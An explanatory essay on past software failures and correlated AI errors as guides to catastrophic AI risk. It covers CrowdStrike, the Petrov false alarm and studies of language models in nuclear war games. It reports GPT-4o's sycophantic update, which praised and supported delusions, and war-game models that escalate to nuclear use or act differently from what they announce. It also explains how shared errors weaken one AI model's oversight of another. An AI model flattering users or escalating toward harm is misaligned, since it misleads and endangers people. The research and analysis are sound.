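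This record is incomplete. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on workplace safety, points out that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who collected such cases for decades, warned in *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (2015) that his list lacked many recent ones. People would almost certainly notice a failure that killed thousands in one place, but deaths scattered across a country are easier to miss. We know of the English deaths only because two economists looked for them in the statistics.

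### Will AI errors stay on this scale?

One argument uses past software failures as a reference class for estimating how likely or how large AI failures will be. Computers have helped run power grids, aircraft, hospitals and telephone networks for about 60 years. Their software has contained countless errors in that time, and the worst known death toll from a software failure is about 2,000. AI systems are also software, and the same institutions will often run them with the same backups.

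People also learn from these failures. GE Energy sent a correction to all the utilities that used its program, more than 100 of them. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 had to add hardware safeguards, and regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX until Boeing changed it. If society responds to AI errors the same way, small disasters should lead to repairs before a large one happens.

The main weakness of this argument is that people have usually kept software away from the most dangerous decisions, or surrounded it with devices that work without it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an earlier model, the Therac-20, which had related software errors but injured nobody because separate circuits and mechanical locks prevented a dangerous beam. The manufacturer left some of these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.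 The Therac-20's clean record would therefore have been a very poor guide to the new machine's safety.

The manufacturer's own safety analysis had a similar flaw. It left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It also put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, a number for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. Only 11 machines were ever installed, and they gave six massive overdoses within two years.

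Past tolls also depended heavily on how many people one system could reach. A radiation machine treats one patient at a time, and an airliner carries a few hundred people. The highest estimate comes from a database that served a whole country. The low tolls partly reflect the narrow responsibilities most software has had, so they would be a poor guide to an AI system that managed the food supply or medical care of millions.

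### Rare events with very large tolls

The worst event so far is a good guide to the worst possible event only if tolls follow a distribution like that of human height, in which extremes are very rare. Some kinds of disaster have heavy tails, meaning extreme events are rare but much more common than a normal distribution would predict. The Task Force found this pattern in the number of customers affected by North American power cuts between 1984 and 1997.

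A common model of a heavy tail is the power law:

Rate of events with at least x deaths = rate of events with at least x₀ deaths × (x₀ / x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly larger events become rarer. Suppose we accept the English estimate and count one event with at least 1,500 deaths in 60 years. We should then expect an event with at least a million deaths about once in 1,500 years if α is 0.5, once in 40,000 years if α is 1, and once in a million years if α is 1.5. These intervals differ by a factor of more than 600, and six cases are far too few for us to determine α, or whether deaths from software follow a power law at all.

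The power law can also exaggerate the danger. A software error in a single airliner can't kill a million people, so the curve must end at some maximum toll for each kind of system. We can't infer that maximum for AI from past tolls, because it depends on what people let AI control.

### The rule of three

Sixty years without a software catastrophe are reassuring, but a simple calculation shows how little they prove on their own. Let q be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, and assume that it stays the same and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without a catastrophe is then

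(1 − q)^n

To find the highest q that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 years without a catastrophe, it gives an upper limit of 3/60, or 5% a year. If the risk were that high, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 20 years would be about 64%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% a year by observation alone would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

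The 5% is only an upper limit. A risk of zero fits the record even better, and what we know about how software failures kill people suggests that the past risk was far below 5%. That knowledge comes from studying particular systems, and the absence of a catastrophe adds little to it.

The blackout software's record was weaker than it sounds. The program had run for three million hours without the fault, but by the same rule, the fault might still occur once in a million hours. More than 100 utilities used the program. If 100 of them ran it continuously, they would accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so the record was consistent with almost one such failure a year among them.

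Counting the billions of decisions software makes each year, instead of counting years, would add little support to the optimistic argument, because routine decisions, like an AI agent's refunds, are poor evidence about the most dangerous ones. If software had made 300 decisions that could each have killed a million people, and none had led to a catastrophe, the limit on the risk from each further decision would be 1%. Nobody knows how many such decisions software has made, and people have tried to keep the number low.

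Choosing a reference class more like today's AI makes the record even shorter. If we count only two years in which AI agents have done consequential work, the exact upper limit is 78% a year, from which we learn almost nothing. The argument from history needs a long record of systems similar to AI agents, but so far the only long record is of systems that differ from them.

### AI in power grids

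Grids have used automation for decades. Relays act in a fraction of a second, and software adjusts power plants to match demand. Machine learning also forecasts demand and the output of wind and solar farms. The newer question is how much of the control room operators' work AI should take over.

So far, grid operators have mostly given generative AI tasks that leave time for a person to check the result. In April 2025, PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, announced a project with Google to use AI in processing applications from new power plants. An error there could delay a plant or lead to a bad investment, but would not immediately disconnect a power line. In July 2025, California's grid operator was preparing to test Genie, a system from the software company OATI that analyses reports of equipment outages, which engineers had been searching by hand. This task is closer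 to daily operations, since a missed outage could leave operators with a wrong picture of the grid, as happened at MISO in 2003.

The existing limits mostly concern people and monitoring. The Task Force's central recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, and Congress did so in 2005. US standards now require certified operators in the positions that control the grid in real time. They also require a separate monitor that alerts operators when the alarm program has failed, a safeguard FirstEnergy lacked. The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk any AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply. It requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them.

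Having a qualified person in the control room is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. All the FirstEnergy and MISO operators involved in the 2003 blackout held the industry's certificate, but it covered little about emergencies. They also trusted their screens over several phone calls that contradicted them. If an AI adviser is nearly always right, the operator overseeing it may find it even harder to notice when the adviser has stopped receiving current data.

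AI might also have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy's operators sat in separate rooms and kept separate handwritten logs, so no one put the warnings together. A system that compared every call with every reading might have detected the problem within minutes. It would have needed an independent way to check that the readings were up to date, because a system relying on the same frozen data could easily have missed the problem too.

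The hardest decision is whether to let AI disconnect customers without human approval. Conventional automatic systems already do this when the grid's frequency falls too low, but FirstEnergy had no scheme that could have cut demand around Cleveland in time. An AI that wrongly cut off 1,500 megawatts would leave a large area without power for perhaps a few hours, while the failure to cut off that much in 2003 led to a blackout of 61,800 megawatts. This favours automatic action with a fixed limit on how much one system can disconnect. The limit would protect much less if many utilities used the same AI and it made the same error at all of them at once.

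## The 2024 CrowdStrike outage and errors that many AI copies share

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In the 2003 blackout, each failed power line overloaded others, but these computers failed together because they had all received the same file. Copies of an AI model can also fail together because they share the same flaw, and experiments show that models from rival companies share many errors too.

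### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends out new versions of the program and also small settings files that specify which patterns of activity the sensor looks for.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch in the design of a new type of pattern, which the company added in February 2024. The type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, a symbol that accepts anything, because the sensor then did not read the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests used a wildcard in that field, and so did the first four patterns of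 this type that the company sent to customers.

On July 19, a new pattern had a specific requirement in the 21st field. When sensors tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, they read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's program for checking settings files before release was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values, so it approved the file. Loading the file on a single test computer would very probably have exposed the fault. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied instead on its March tests, the checking program and the earlier successful releases.

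CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the settings files went to all customers at once. CrowdStrike released the faulty one at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then it had reached the 8.5 million computers, a figure from Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*.

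Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Many of those crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. The outage grounded flights, took television channels off the air and disrupted banks and hospitals, as ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* reported. About 99% of the sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the outage began.

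CrowdStrike now releases settings files in stages too, and checks for problems after each stage. If it had first sent the July file to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

### One update for 500 million people

AI developers release updates in much the same way as CrowdStrike released its faulty settings file. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it was too flattering and agreeable. It praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) described reports that it had supported delusions and destructive plans.

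OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, scores that determine which kinds of answer become more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

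OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

The trial with a small number of users was a kind of staged release. It failed to catch the harm because flattered users counted in the update's favour, whereas a crashed computer would count against an update in any test.

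OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had learned from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Nobody had to repair computers by hand, but OpenAI could not undo decisions that people had already made on the model's advice.

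This case is only partly an example of an AI mistake. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the flattery was misalignment because the model's training caused it. OpenAI's staff made an honest error in releasing the model. A factual error in the same update, such as a wrong drug dose, would have reached the same users just as quickly.

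### Many small errors or one large one

When many AI copies share an error, the harm can come in one catastrophe instead of many smaller disasters, even though the average harm is the same. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each let an AI system set drug doses, and each system has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of an error that kills 1,000 patients. If the errors are independent, about one hospital a year has such a disaster. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, no one dies from such an error in most years, but about once in 1,000 years a million people die. Both cases average 1,000 deaths a year.

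The formula for expected catastrophes could easily leave out this risk, because N counts decisions that could each cause a catastrophe, and no single hospital's decision to use the system could do that. When many organisations use the same model, N should also include decisions about the model itself, such as whether to release an update.

### How often models make the same error

Organisations could try to protect themselves by consulting models from different companies, but this works well only if the models make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, and the other 349 models' answers to 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer among the questions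 that both got wrong.

In the smaller group of models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In the larger group, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

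Some of this agreement may not mean much. If the answer key is wrong on a question, every model that answers correctly will seem to share an error. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But that explanation is not very reassuring, because tempting wrong answers are the ones a second opinion should catch.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what happens when one model checks another. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Without this correction, accurate models would look more alike than they are, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure also depends on which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly.

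The researchers had nine models judge answers from 39 others without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The effect was weaker but remained after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model did better, getting 51% right compared with the small Qwen model's 41%.

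Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar errors. Both studies tested models that are now old, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so they can't show how often today's agents fail together in long tasks.

Newer studies also find that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

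*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always rise and fall together. Correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is only approximate. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

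Buying AI models from more companies may not reduce shared errors much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 when they judged which of two answers was better, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated markets. In the first paper, the correlation between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. A less accurate model could therefore be a useful check because it fails on different cases, though the contrast was less clear on a second set of questions, which covered safety.

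### A thousand advisers who count as two

A standard formula converts these correlations into a number of independent opinions. Suppose n advisers each estimate some quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent advisers, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. Correlated advisers are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

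Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 advisers and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the effective number of advisers is 1,000 / 500.5, or about two. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many advisers there are.

| Correlation between errors | 10 advisers count as | 1,000 advisers count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
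| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. Independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

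When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened in about 0.02% of cases. An official who sees nine systems give the same answer could easily be far too confident in it. Human annotators also shared errors, but much less than these models did, with ten annotators counting as four to six independent ones.

Voting can still help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product data. Their average correlation was 0.36, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but together they were more accurate than any one alone. Adding a different family of models helped more than giving the same model new instructions.

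The effective number describes how much averaging reduces ordinary errors, but a catastrophe may depend on the rare case in which every system is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often this happens. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. Voting could not have helped on these, because no model gave the correct answer. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%. However, 17 is a small number, and a few of those problems may have had faulty reference answers.

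The same problem affects safeguards in which one AI reviews another. Suppose an agent and a reviewer each err in one case in 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in 10,000, and the reviewer catches 99% of the agent's errors. For two systems with the same error rate p, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With ρ = 0.5, the agent and the reviewer are both wrong in about one case in 200, fifty times as often as if their errors were independent. The reviewer catches only about half of the agent's errors, so d in the formula falls from 0.99 to 0.495. Testing each system separately would not reveal this, because each would still be right 99% of the time.

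### Why firms choose the same system

Organisations may have good reasons to use the same AI even if they would all be better off with different ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple model of hiring. "Monoculture" is a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan also showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average even in normal times. Most writers had assumed that it improves decisions in normal times and does harm only when conditions change unexpectedly.

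In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. As an invented example, suppose a large pool contains one outstanding candidate. A human evaluator ranks that person first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. When either fails to do so, the candidate ends up far down the list.

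If both firms use human evaluators, the chance that at least one of them finds the candidate is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If both use the algorithm, it is 80%, because the second firm to choose has no new information. Each firm's chance of hiring the candidate falls from 42% to 40%. But a firm that returned to its human evaluator while its rival kept the algorithm would have only a 36% chance. Neither firm has a reason to switch back on its own, although both would prefer that they both used human evaluators.

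This loss is modest. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in a more general version of the model, the firms' choices always achieve at least half of the best possible total value. But the proof assumes that the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the advice is consistently wrong about some candidates, as it would be with a shared AI mistake, the loss has no such limit.

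Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the dangers of monoculture are exaggerated. A common objection to monoculture is that a person rejected by a shared algorithm will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm, so as many people find work as before, though not always the same people. This is a good reply for hiring, but not for a shared medical error, because the number of patients it can harm isn't fixed.

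### The case for a shared model

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that monoculture may make faults easier to find and remove. If 1,000 organisations use 1,000 different systems, people may have to find and fix 1,000 faults. A company that runs one model for all those organisations can fix a fault everywhere at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

A shared error is also easier to notice, as it was when 8.5 million computers crashed. If an AI system gives dangerous advice to one patient in 10,000, a hospital that treats 10,000 patients a year will see about one case a year and may blame bad luck. A thousand such hospitals using the same system will together see about 1,000 cases, enough to reveal a pattern if someone collects the reports.

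Both arguments seem right for errors that have quick and obvious effects, as most software failures do. Hedden and Raghavan add that a company could keep the benefits of variety by combining many different algorithms into one shared system, though they are unsure how practical this is. The experiments on correlated errors suggest that combining today's leading models would add less variety than their number implies.

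### When the harm is slow or hard to see

Correcting an error quickly does little good if people discover it too late. Suppose a popular medical assistant recommends a combination of drugs that seems to work well but causes fatal organ damage in 2% of patients after two years. If 50 million people follow the advice, a million of them will die. The developer could correct the model within an hour of the first reports, but most of the victims would already have taken the drugs.

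An error in widely used AI advice could kill many people without anything looking unusual. Heart disease and strokes kill almost 20 million people a year. If the error raised that number by 1%, about 200,000 more people would die each year, or a million in five years. No doctor could detect a 1% increase among their own patients. Researchers would normally compare people who received the advice with people who did not, but this is difficult if nearly everyone has received it. In the English Covid case, Fetzer and Graeber could estimate the deaths only because the spreadsheet error had affected some districts much more than others.

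To kill a million people, a mistake like this would have to affect a large share of the world's patients and go unnoticed for years. Doctors, drug regulators and clinical trials all make this less likely, and different patients would receive different advice. But these safeguards could weaken if doctors relied on the same few models for a second opinion.

Staged release helps only if each stage lasts long enough for the harm to appear and the developer measures the right thing. A one-week trial would not reveal damage that takes two years to appear, and OpenAI's trial measured whether users were pleased. A developer could keep a randomly chosen group on the older model for several years and compare the health of the two groups, which is impossible once everyone has the new model. But people kept on the older model would have to wait for real improvements, and researchers would need access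 to medical records.

Delaying an update that closes a security hole is also dangerous, because attackers may use the hole before everyone has the fix. Similar pressure probably helps explain why CrowdStrike's settings files skipped the usual stages. CrowdStrike uses these files to respond quickly to new threats, and it released the faulty one to gather data on possible new methods of attack.

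## The 1983 Soviet false alarm and AI judgment in rare crises

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile during its flight of about half an hour from the United States to Russia. For a mistaken launch, r in the formula is zero, so avoiding disaster depends on d, the chance that someone recognises a false alarm in time. A mistaken launch is also one of the few errors that could directly kill more than a million people.

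On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human to make the final decision about nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. Such crises are so rare that it is hard to find out whether an AI system would have judged as well.

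### Five missiles that did not exist

Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that received data from Oko, a new network of satellites built to detect American missile launches. Shortly after midnight, the centre's computers reported one missile heading for the Soviet Union, then four more. They gave the warning the highest reliability rating.

Petrov reported a malfunction. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars, which were more reliable but could detect missiles only some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. But *Happy Stanislav Petrov Day* (Matey-Coste, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 and felt relief only after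 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight. The sun, the satellites and some high clouds had lined up in a rare way, and the software misidentified the reflected light as the exhaust of rising missiles. Engineers corrected the fault by checking the data against readings from a satellite in a different orbit.

The alarm came at a dangerous time. Less than four weeks earlier, the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

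### How close was it to a launch?

Petrov became known as the man who saved the world from nuclear war (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*). Matey-Coste writes that the Soviet high command would presumably have responded to a warning from him with a nuclear counterattack. This assumes the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, before any American missile had landed.

Some specialists on Soviet nuclear forces reject that assumption. On their account, the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with its surviving weapons. By 1983 the military was working on a way to launch during an attack, but even then it would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A confirmed warning would at most have led to a preliminary command that made the forces ready to fire. The alarm also went up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres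 would have assessed it.

Others think the danger was greater. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, called the false alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war, because the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to retaliate quickly. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought a confirmed warning might have persuaded Soviet leaders to strike first.

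The evidence about Soviet procedures suggests that an immediate launch was unlikely. It is less reassuring about the following hours, when Soviet forces might have been on higher alert and American forces might have raised theirs in response. Petrov was one of several safeguards, and we don't know how well the others would have worked that month.

### The North American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

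On November 9, 1979, the screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow entered the live warning display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who loaded a training tape. But the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion and notes that NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure.

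Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. According to another National Security Archive document collection, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that neither the warning satellites nor the radars showed any sign of an attack, so commanders cancelled the alert.

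Petrov's main argument would have failed in this case, because 1,400 missiles is what a real first strike would look like. Independent sensors exposed the error, and fairly calm relations with Moscow helped.

In June 1980, a NORAD computer sent out false missile counts. Its messages normally reported "000" missiles, but a failed 46-cent chip apparently replaced some of the zeros with twos. Command posts saw reports of 2 missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. The error returned three days later while NORAD was looking for its cause. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that tests had not made the suspect chip fail again and that an unrelated fault might set off another alert. He trusted "human safeguards", the people who read the data, to prevent any irreversible action.

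Scott Sagan, whose research on nuclear close calls supports the theory of normal accidents, was less confident. He pointed out that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles or if the alarm had come during a political crisis. Journalists also asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert, raise their own and start a chain reaction. A US official would not rule this out. The two warning systems were thus coupled, though neither side intended it.

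### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. As an invented example, suppose that the odds of an attack in any given hour are 1 in 10 million, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm once in 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. In a billion hours there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. There would also be 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means a real attack is then

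99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

An officer who treats every alarm as false would be right 99% of the time, even without looking at the screen. That figure depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, and an attack is more likely in a crisis. It also depends on other sensors. If radars that would detect 99% of real attacks show nothing, the odds of a real attack are a hundred times lower.

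| Chance of attack in a given hour | After the satellite alarm | After radars show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

Petrov's estimate of 50-50 matches the middle row, where an attack is a hundred times more likely than in calm times. If he had waited and the radars had detected nothing, the probability of a real attack would have fallen to about 1%. But the radars couldn't detect missiles for the first several minutes, so the lack of a detection during that time was no evidence against an attack. Even after that, it would be only weak evidence if the same fault affected both kinds of sensor.

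The bottom row describes a severe crisis, in which officers could reasonably believe a false alarm. Tension therefore raises the danger by making people more willing to believe the alarm and less confident that they can rule out an attack when radar detects nothing.

### Why good test results may not carry over

No country with early-warning satellites has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so developers would have to train an AI system on simulated ones. They would probably include many so that the system could learn to recognise an attack. If half of the training examples were attacks, a system with the detection and false-alarm rates above would learn to treat an alarm as a 99.999% chance of attack. In calm times, the same alarm means an attack only 1% of the time. The system's confidence would be correct for its training data but far too high in use, unless its developers adjusted it for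 how rare attacks are.

That adjustment is simple arithmetic if someone knows the true rate, but it doesn't help with inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations a system was trained or tested on. A program that sorts signals into "launch" and "no launch" has no category for sunlight on clouds. It picks whichever category the signal resembles more, possibly with high confidence, because its confidence score measures resemblance to known examples. The false-alarm rate from earlier tests is then a poor guide to what the program will do.

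More testing can't easily solve the problem. For an alarm in calm times to have a 99% chance of being real, false alarms would have to occur no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take 3 billion hours without a false alarm, or about 340,000 years of operation. Engineers can run simulations much faster, but they can only simulate faults they have thought of.

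Oko followed rules that its designers had written, so its failure doesn't show that modern AI would make the same error. A language model's training data includes accounts of Petrov, solar reflections and failed chips, and the model could draw on this knowledge in a situation that its developers never simulated. The best available evidence on whether it would do so under pressure comes from war games.

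### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in war games, simulated conflicts in which the models made decisions for invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. All five models are now long out of date.

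*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

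At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more severe one. Only the side that took the action knew the escalation was unintended, so the opponent had to guess, much as Petrov did. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. In one case, it had ordered several tactical strikes that it described as controlled and strictly limited to military targets. By the definition used here, the resulting war was a mistake, although the model had knowingly started a limited nuclear attack.

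The most important result for testing is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often when games had a deadline. It lost every open-ended game and used the weapons in 17% of them. In games with a time limit, it used them every time and won 75%. An evaluator who tested it only without deadlines would have called it restrained, and perhaps too passive.

Its opponents made the same error. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the final turn because GPT-5.2 had a pattern of threatening more than it did, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike. The prediction fitted the earlier turns well, but the deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

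Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from the effects of other scenario details.

### A different test with different results

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The researchers, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, had experts write 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, including 76 about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising. In the escalation scenarios, they sometimes added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

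In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. The answers also varied a lot between identical runs, which an adviser who asked only once would not have seen. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

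Consistency was no guarantee of restraint. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from counting single answers in one study and whole games in the other. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each time, so a typical game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

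1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

A small risk per answer can therefore add up to a large one over a long crisis. The total still does not reach 95%, and decisions in a real game are not independent, since one nuclear strike makes the next more likely. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use when asked single questions, but it used nuclear weapons in all of Payne's games that had a deadline.

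Even the language of the question can affect a model's recommendation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of nine rounds in a conflict over an invented resource and asked for one decision in the tenth, changing only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The military facts were identical, so where the recommendations differed, at least one must have depended on something irrelevant.

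### Are the models warlike, or are the games?

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that AI models' difficulty de-escalating may come from their training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been published about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely become training data.

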